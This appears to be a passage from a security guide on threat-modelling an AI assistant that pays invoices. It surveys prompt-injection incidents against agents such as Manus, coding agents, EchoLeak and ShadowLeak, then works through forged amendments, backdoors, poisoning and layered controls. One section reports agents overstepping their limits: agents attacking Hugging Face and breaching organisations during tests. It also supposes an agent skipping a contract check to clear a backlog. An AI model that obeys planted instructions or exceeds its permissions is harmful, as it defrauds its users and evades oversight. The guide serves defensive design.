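**Manus** is an AI agent that can read a user's Gmail. According to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, researchers at Salt Labs first sent it hidden instructions by email. Manus began to follow them, stopped only because a security check judged the action dangerous, and warned the user. The researchers then sent harmless test code in disguise. Manus ran the code while trying to decode the email, and warned the user afterwards.

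The warning was correct but came too late to serve as a control. A monitor in the invoice assistant would fail in the same way if it alerted the clerk only after the bank had accepted a fraudulent payment.

**Coding agents.** eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* describes research that the security company Novee presented at the 2026 Black Hat conference. On GitHub, outsiders can report a bug in a public project by opening an issue, and some projects have an agent process new issues automatically. Novee showed that one malicious issue could let an attacker run code, steal credentials and tamper with the software the project distributes.

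The flaws were in the three companies' own projects, which ran on default settings. If the people who built the agents hadn't noticed the danger, a small customer probably wouldn't either. Real attackers have also targeted coding assistants, as in the Amazon Q incident that OWASP lists.

**Instagram.** The case with the most victims involved Meta's AI-assisted tool for people locked out of their Instagram accounts, who could ask it to email them a password reset link. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, explains that the system failed to check whether the email address belonged to the account. Anyone could name somebody else's account and receive the link, without using hidden instructions. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) put the number of people affected at 20,225 and say the breach began on 17 April and was discovered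 on 31 May.

this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* describes hackers tricking a chatbot, while Meta insists that the tool itself worked and that the bug was in separate code. On either account, the remedy is for ordinary code to compare the two addresses and refuse a mismatch, whatever the chatbot has agreed to. Accounts with two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, stayed safe even after a reset.

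In its letter, Meta calls its Nebraska figure of 37 users an upper bound, because some of those users may have been recovering their own accounts. The total of 20,225 is probably an upper bound for the same reason.

Researchers continue to demonstrate similar attacks. PromptArmor found that one malicious email could make the email assistant Superhuman send the contents of dozens of other messages to an attacker, and Superhuman quickly fixed the problem. In November 2026, The Hacker News reported that researchers had used a web page to extract private conversations from Meta's Muse agent without triggering an approval prompt. Meta has also fixed that flaw.

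### Agents as a source of harm

In several 2026 incidents, the threat came from the agent itself rather than an outside attacker. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) attributes a July attack on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, to OpenAI's own agents. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026).

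None of Dehghantanha's five kinds of attacker is in this position, but OWASP's list covers it under misaligned behaviour (T7) and rogue agents (T13). These incidents show that such entries belong in a threat model even when nobody is attacking the system.

Unlike an outside attacker, an agent that goes too far already has valid credentials, and there may be no planted text for a filter to find. Information-flow labels may not help either. Suppose a manager tells the invoice assistant to clear every overdue invoice by Friday. The contract search stops working, so the assistant schedules the payments without checking the terms. FIDES would label the assistant's plan as trusted if it came only from the manager's instruction. A daily payment cap or a missing permission still works, because neither depends on the reason for the action.

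A test environment that is isolated on a diagram may not be isolated in practice, as Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations show. Before testing a new version of the assistant, the invoice company should try to reach the bank, the live mailbox and the open internet from inside the test environment. Every attempt should fail, and the company should repeat the check whenever someone changes the network. The test copy should also use fake suppliers and passwords that work nowhere else, so that a gap in the network doesn't expose real money.

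Such a check covers only the routes an engineer thought to try, and an agent may try others. Someone outside the test environment should therefore watch for traffic that isn't supposed to exist.

These cases don't show how likely an office assistant is to behave this way. The incidents at Hugging Face and at the three organisations happened during cybersecurity tests, where models practise breaking into systems. The reports of damaged files that Zhong and colleagues collected are closer to everyday use, but they don't provide a rate either.

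### What incident reports leave out

The number of published incidents depends on several things besides the number of attacks. If $N$ is the number of attempts, $s$ the share that succeed, $d$ the share of successes that somebody notices, and $p$ the share of those that somebody publishes, then

$$\text{published incidents}=N\times s\times d\times p$$

These invented figures both give ten published incidents:

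| | Attempts | Succeed | Noticed | Published | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many weak attempts | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 10% | 10 |
| Few effective attempts | 1,000 | 10% | 50% | 20% | 10 |

The ten reports look the same in both cases. In the first, the systems resist almost every attempt, but attackers try so often that 1,000 succeed. In the second, one attempt in ten succeeds, so a company that has seen no attacks yet should still tighten its permissions.

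A company may never find out that its contract prices leaked, whereas a missed payment will come to light when the supplier complains. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, a 2025 demonstration in which an email made ChatGPT's research agent send out data from a user's inbox. The request came from the AI service's own servers, so the customer's security software might have recorded nothing. EchoLeak could also keep Copilot from citing the malicious email as a source. Microsoft says nobody exploited EchoLeak. Its statement is important evidence because Microsoft can see more than its customers can, but outsiders can't easily check it.

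Publication is selective too. The Instagram figures are public because Meta reported the breach to state officials. A company that loses €12,000 to a fraudulent invoice may tell only its bank. Security researchers have much more reason to publish attacks that worked than to write about a product that resisted them. A long list of published flaws may mean that a product is unsafe, or that many people have tested it.

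Readers can also mistake a demonstration for an attack. *EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study, calls the flaw it describes the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. The flaw was in a real product, but it had no known victims. Severity scores can add to the confusion because they measure how serious a flaw is, not whether anyone has used it. Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

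Demonstrations still belong in a threat model because they prove that an attack was possible in a product people were using. For each case it cites, a team could note whether researchers demonstrated the attack, an outsider attempted it, or someone suffered a loss. EchoLeak would go in the first group, most of the malicious instructions on web pages in the second, and the Instagram hijackings in the third.

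## A threat model worked through for an assistant that pays invoices

The invoice assistant's diagram is finished, so its engineer can now list who might attack the system, how, and what would stop them. The numbers below are invented where no measurements exist.

### Assets and attackers

Besides the money, supplier records, contracts and model, the assets include the assistant's passwords and the archive the model is trained on. MAESTRO's *Templates* advise always tracing an agent's credentials as critical assets, because whoever steals them gets all the agent's permissions. The list of suppliers' phone numbers is also an asset, since staff use it to check suspicious requests.

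What an attacker can do depends mostly on what they can write to.

| Attacker | What they can write to |
|---|---|
| A dishonest supplier | Its own emails and invoices, some contract wording and, through finished cases, part of the archive |
| An outsider with a mailbox | Emails to the company, which carry a real supplier's address if the mailbox is stolen |
| An insider | Depending on the job, the contract index, the archive, the supplier records, the phone list or the approval rules |
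| A compromised software vendor | The model's weights, or the code and description of a tool |
| The agent acting beyond its task | Whatever its tools can change, and the text of its requests to the clerk |

*Templates* recommends including a compromised agent among the attackers in every such threat model. MAESTRO's *Worked Example*, a complete threat model of a customer-support agent, lists six attackers but omits the agent itself, so this entry is evidently easy to forget. For the invoice assistant, the entry also covers an agent that does more than it should without anyone attacking it.

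### The threat table

| Part | Route | Boundary crossed | Kind of evidence | Control | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Hidden text in an invoice triggers many small payments | Mailbox to model input, then model output to tools | Experiments, and demonstrations on real products | Without the clerk, the payment system pays only open orders, up to €5,000 a day | Real orders paid too early |
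| Agent | The assistant skips the contract check to clear a backlog | Model output to tools | Incidents, several of them during cybersecurity tests | The payment system refuses a payment with no logged contract check | Harmful actions that satisfy every rule |
| Agent | An email gets the assistant to copy a rival's prices into a payment reference | Mailbox to model input, then model output to tools | Deduction from the design | Ordinary code writes the reference | Hints from the timing of payments |
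| Retrieved documents | A forged contract amendment supports a change of bank details | Contract index to model input, then the approval screen | Experiments on retrieval, and reported frauds without AI | A call to a phone number held outside the system | A hijacked phone line, or a dishonest employee at the supplier |
| Model | The model arrives with a backdoor | Outside developer to company | Experiments on small models | A signature check, plus the payment limits | A backdoor that the developer signed and that stays within the limits |
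| Data pipeline | An insider adds false cases to the archive | Archive to training job | Experiments on fine-tuning | Few people can edit the archive, and each can add only a limited number of cases | Backdoors that need only a few examples |
| Data pipeline | A fraud that nobody noticed becomes a training example | Archive to training job | Deduction from the design | The company holds each case back for 60 days before training on it | Frauds that come to light later than that |
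| Approval path | A flood of requests hides a fraudulent one | The approval screen | A study of paid testers, and surveys | Fixed rules settle routine cases, and account changes get their own queue | Inattention in a busy week |
| Approval path | Somebody changes the account after the clerk approves the payment | The approval screen, on the way back | Deduction from the design | The approval covers the account number and expires | An account that was already wrong |

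Two of the rows exist only because this company retrains its model. *Worked Example* assumes that the support agent's company uses a model through a provider's service and can't change the model's weights, which lowers the risk of model poisoning. OWASP's threat model for an agent that processes expense claims includes an attack closer to the invoice company's situation. A fraudster keeps submitting slightly altered false claims until the agent, which adapts to what it processes, starts treating them as normal. The invoice assistant's monthly training job could have the same effect more slowly.

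### One forged amendment, from upload to payment

A false passage in the contract index can't redirect a payment by itself, but it can help a thief get a supplier's record changed.

Suppose a thief takes over a mailbox at Norwell, one of the suppliers, and emails the company a contract amendment with a copied signature and a new account number. An employee uploads it to the index. Two weeks later, the thief sends an invoice for €12,000 and asks for payment to the new account. The assistant searches the index, finds the amendment and proposes updating Norwell's record. The clerk sees the old and new account numbers, Norwell's real email address and the amendment, finds them consistent, and approves the update. The company sends the money on the due date. A few weeks later, Norwell asks where it is.

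People fall for the same fraud without any AI. The Ohio Auditor of State's *Payment Re-Direct and Business Email Compromise Schemes* (2024) describes a recreation district that sent $713,094 to a false account after receiving emails from an address slightly different from the real vendor's. Nobody independently checked the request.

The route has five steps, and each needs a probability that assumes all the earlier steps have happened:

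| Step | Probability (invented) |
|---|---|
| $I$: staff index the forged amendment | 0.20 |
| $R$: the search returns it | 0.90 |
| $B$: the assistant believes it and proposes the change | 0.30 |
| $A$: the clerk approves | 0.70 |
| $M$: the money leaves before anyone stops it | 0.90 |

$$P(\text{loss})=P(I)\,P(R\mid I)\,P(B\mid I,R)\,P(A\mid I,R,B)\,P(M\mid I,R,B,A)$$

$$=0.20\times0.90\times0.30\times0.70\times0.90\approx0.034$$

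Each attempt therefore has about a 3.4% chance of costing the company €12,000. The formula holds even if the steps influence each other, as long as each probability is conditional on the steps before it. That is hard to ensure because companies usually test each part by itself.

### When one document deceives both the model and the clerk

Suppose the company tests the clerk on a random sample of forged amendments, and the clerk approves 30% of them. Using 0.30 instead of 0.70 in the calculation lowers the chance of loss to about 1.5%. That estimate is too low because, at work, the clerk sees only the forgeries that the assistant accepted, which are mostly the more convincing ones.

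Suppose the search has returned 2,000 forged amendments, 500 carefully made and 1,500 crude. The assistant and the clerk each accept 10% of the crude ones and 90% of the careful ones.

| | Crude | Careful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged amendments returned by the search | 1,500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| The assistant believes them | 150 | 450 | 600 |
| The clerk then approves them | 15 | 405 | 420 |

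The clerk would also approve 600, or 30%, if shown all 2,000. If the clerk's decisions were independent of the assistant's, the clerk would approve 30% of the assistant's 600 proposals, or 180. The clerk actually approves 420, or 70%. The clerk and the assistant never influence each other in this example, and they fail together only because the same documents are hard for both. A confident summary from the assistant could push the clerk's approval rate above 70%.

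The usual argument for having several layers of defence leaves this out. If layer $i$ misses an attack with probability $m_i$ and the layers fail independently, the attack gets through with probability $\prod_i m_i$, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains. In an example from *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), five layers that each fail 1% of the time have, under the same assumption, a one in ten billion chance of all failing together.

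Knight and Leveson compared programs that different people had written separately to the same specification. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes in the same hard places. Asking another company's model to check the assistant may not help much either, since the two models may make the same mistakes. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites research in which models from different vendors agreed on most of the cases where both were wrong.

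*Worked Example* correctly claims that breaking any link in a poisoning chain prevents the attack, but a company can't assume that each link adds the same protection. It should measure how often the clerk catches forgeries that have already fooled the assistant.

### Three ways to strengthen the route

The company could buy a better injection filter, add a second approver who sees the same screen, or have someone call Norwell on a phone number kept outside the system. The table shows the effect of each change on the same 2,000 forgeries.

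| Change | Forgeries that still get approved | Chance of loss per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 420 | 3.4% |
| Better injection filter | 388 | 3.1% |
| Second approver, same screen | 366 | 3.0% |
| Phone call for every change of account | 21 | 0.17% |

The filter in this example removes 80% of the crude forgeries and 5% of the careful ones. It would catch 61% of the forgeries in a test but prevent only 8% of the losses, because careful forgeries cause nearly all the losses. The 5% figure may be too high, since the filter that Choi and colleagues tested caught none of their forged facts.

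The second approver accepts forgeries at the same rates as the clerk, 10% of crude ones and 90% of careful ones. If we applied the 30% acceptance rate from the random sample, we would expect only 126 forgeries to get through, but 366 do. Even the figure of 366 assumes that each approver decides independently.

Hospitals have tried something similar by having a second nurse check each dose of certain medicines. Westbrook and colleagues, cited in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, found that only about 1% of these checks were fully independent, even where nurses carried out more than 90% of the required checks. In most, the first nurse's words or actions influenced the second, and such checks did not significantly reduce errors. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an ethnographic study of children's wards, describes a process that was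 "performative at best", in which nurses gave the second signature because a rule required it.

Some hospital evidence does favor double-checking. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* associates it with 30% less risk of a missed dose. The paper also cites a systematic review that found too little evidence to prefer two checkers to one, partly because most studies hadn't established whether the checks were independent. A second check may well be less effective against forged invoices than against honest mistakes, because forgers design invoices to look right.

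The phone call works differently because the person who answers doesn't rely on the forged amendment. Norwell's accounts department knows its own account number, and a better signature on the forgery doesn't change the answer. The call's assumed failure rate is therefore 5% for both crude and careful forgeries. The call fails when, for instance, the thief has redirected Norwell's phone line or a Norwell employee is part of the fraud.

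This protection weakens if the forged document can influence whether the clerk calls. Suppose the clerk decides when to call and skips the call for 30% of the careful forgeries because they look convincing. About 136 forgeries then get through instead of 21, and the chance of loss rises to 1.1%. The payment system should therefore refuse every new account until somebody has recorded a call.

The phone number used for a verification call matters as much as the call itself. The Ohio Auditor's guidance forbids using contact details from the request but allows a number from a prior invoice, which is risky here because the thief may have sent that invoice too. A separate phone list is safer, as long as neither the assistant nor anyone who approves payments can edit it.

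Voice cloning is a smaller threat to this control than it may seem, because a cloned voice is most useful to a thief who calls the company. When the company makes the call, the thief must also get control of the line. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that email payment frauds using AI-written messages or cloned voices cost businesses more than $30 million in 2025, and that the FBI thinks its counts of AI-assisted crime may be too low.

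A company can combine several of these controls. TMLIRP, a risk pool for local governments in Texas, asks for a call to a trusted number on file and two levels of approval for wire transfers. It warns members that skipping the call could affect their coverage. TMLIRP's advice comes from people who see the claims, but neither it nor the Ohio Auditor has published figures on how many frauds such calls stop.

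### Ranking threats when the evidence is thin

*Templates* includes a card for each threat with fields for severity and likelihood, but none for the evidence behind the likelihood. The engineer should add one, because a "likely" rating based on reported thefts deserves different treatment from one based on a guess in a meeting.

Using a range instead of a single number also helps. Suppose the forged amendment would cost €12,000 and has between a 1% and a 20% chance of succeeding in a given year. The expected loss is between €120 and €2,400 a year. A backdoored model might cost €100,000 before anyone noticed, with a yearly chance between 0.001% and 2%, which gives an expected loss of €1 to €2,000. The two ranges mostly overlap, so these estimates can't be used to rank the threats, and comparing the middle of each range would hide that overlap.

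Anyone who steals a supplier's mailbox can try the forged amendment, while planting a backdoor takes access to the developer or the archive. There is also much better evidence that criminals attempt the forgery. *Business Email Compromise* (2024), a notice from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), describes scams in which criminals take over real email accounts to divert payments. IC3 recorded $3 billion in losses to such scams in 2025, second only to investment fraud. That total shows that the fraud is common, though it doesn't measure any one company's risk.

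The company should therefore address the forged amendment first, then hidden text that triggers small payments, which any outsider can attempt by email. The insider who edits the archive comes next, because the edit takes an afternoon and can be hard to detect. The backdoored model can wait a little, since the payment limits already restrict what it could do.

Often the company only needs to judge whether an attack is likely enough to justify a control, which is much easier than estimating its exact probability. Suppose the company changes 40 suppliers' account numbers a year and each phone call costs €10 of somebody's time, or €400 a year in total. In the example, a call cuts the chance of loss from 3.4% to 0.17%, which on a €12,000 payment saves about €390 per attempt. The calls pay for themselves if thieves try roughly once a year.

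Some uncertainty doesn't change how the controls rank. If staff indexed a forged amendment 5% of the time instead of 20%, every figure in the comparison of controls would fall to a quarter of its value. The phone call would still beat the filter and the second approver by the same factor, although it would then take about four attempts a year to pay for itself.

### Writing controls that a test can prove wrong

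"The clerk reviews changes of bank details" is hard to test, because nearly anything the clerk does would count as a review. MAESTRO recommends writing each assumption in a threat model as a statement that could turn out to be false. Its example of a bad assumption is "The system is mostly secure." The same discipline suits controls:

| Vague control | Testable claim | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk reviews changes of bank details | No new account number takes effect without an unexpired approval that names it | Submit one change with no approval, one with an expired approval and one with a digit altered. All three must fail |
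| Staff call the supplier | For every change, someone calls the number on the separate list before the new account takes effect | Plant a request that contains a different phone number, and check which one staff dial |
| The assistant can't spend too much | Without the clerk, the assistant can't schedule more than €5,000 a day | Replace the model with a script that keeps requesting payments of €499 against test orders |
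| The filter catches planted documents | The filter flags at least 90% of new forgeries and at most 1% of genuine contracts | Have someone who has studied the filter write 200 forgeries, and run them with 1,000 genuine contracts |

A script is better than the model for testing the spending limit, because the model might behave well during the test and the limit has to hold when it doesn't. A single payment over €5,000 disproves the claim that the limit holds. The claim about the filter concerns a rate, so testing it requires a stated number of attempts and a pass mark chosen before the test.

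Engineers can practise on FinBot, a simulated vendor-payment system described in *FinBot CTF Is Live* (OWASP GenAI Security Project, 2026). They can attack its invoice-processing agents, for example through malicious vendor data that flows into administrators' AI workflows. *OWASP FinBot Lab* (Oakley and Modalavalasa, 2026) gives the example of an agent that approves a $50,000 invoice because its description contains the words "CFO pre-approved". The same invoice would be a good test for the invoice assistant, because those words should change nothing in the payment system.

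A precise rule still does nothing if no code enforces it. An analysis of FinBot by Open Agent AI Security (2026) lists strict requirements, such as a fraud check that runs before every approval and that no setting can switch off, but finds that these rules exist only in natural language. Each claim in the invoice company's threat model should therefore name the code that enforces it or, where no code can, the person responsible.

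### What should reopen the threat model

For each risk that remains after the controls are in place, MAESTRO recommends naming an owner, a review date and the events that should prompt an earlier review. The company should choose those events in advance, because the person adding a feature may not realise that it affects a threat elsewhere in the system.

| Event | Example | What to check again |
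|---|---|---|
| A new tool | The assistant can now reply to suppliers | Whether a hidden instruction could send out contract prices |
| A new data source | Suppliers can upload amendments to the index themselves | Who can write to the index. The chance of a forgery getting in could go from 20% to nearly 100% |
| A model update | The developer releases a new base model | Tests of injection, forged documents and tool calls, with no results carried over from the old model |
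| A change in approval rules | The limit for payments without the clerk rises from €500 to €5,000 | The daily cap, and which frauds now avoid the clerk |

The training job also produces a new model every month, and a full review each time would soon become a formality. It makes more sense to run the automated tests on each one before it goes into service, and to reopen the threat model only if a test result gets worse or the training data comes from a new source.

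Approval rules can also change without anyone recognizing it. A manager might exempt long-standing suppliers from the phone call because they find it annoying, even though their mailboxes are the ones a thief would most want to take over. Someone reorganizing the software might move the phone list into the supplier records, where an attacker who can change an account number may also be able to change the phone number. The calculation would still use a 5% failure rate for the call until someone corrected it.
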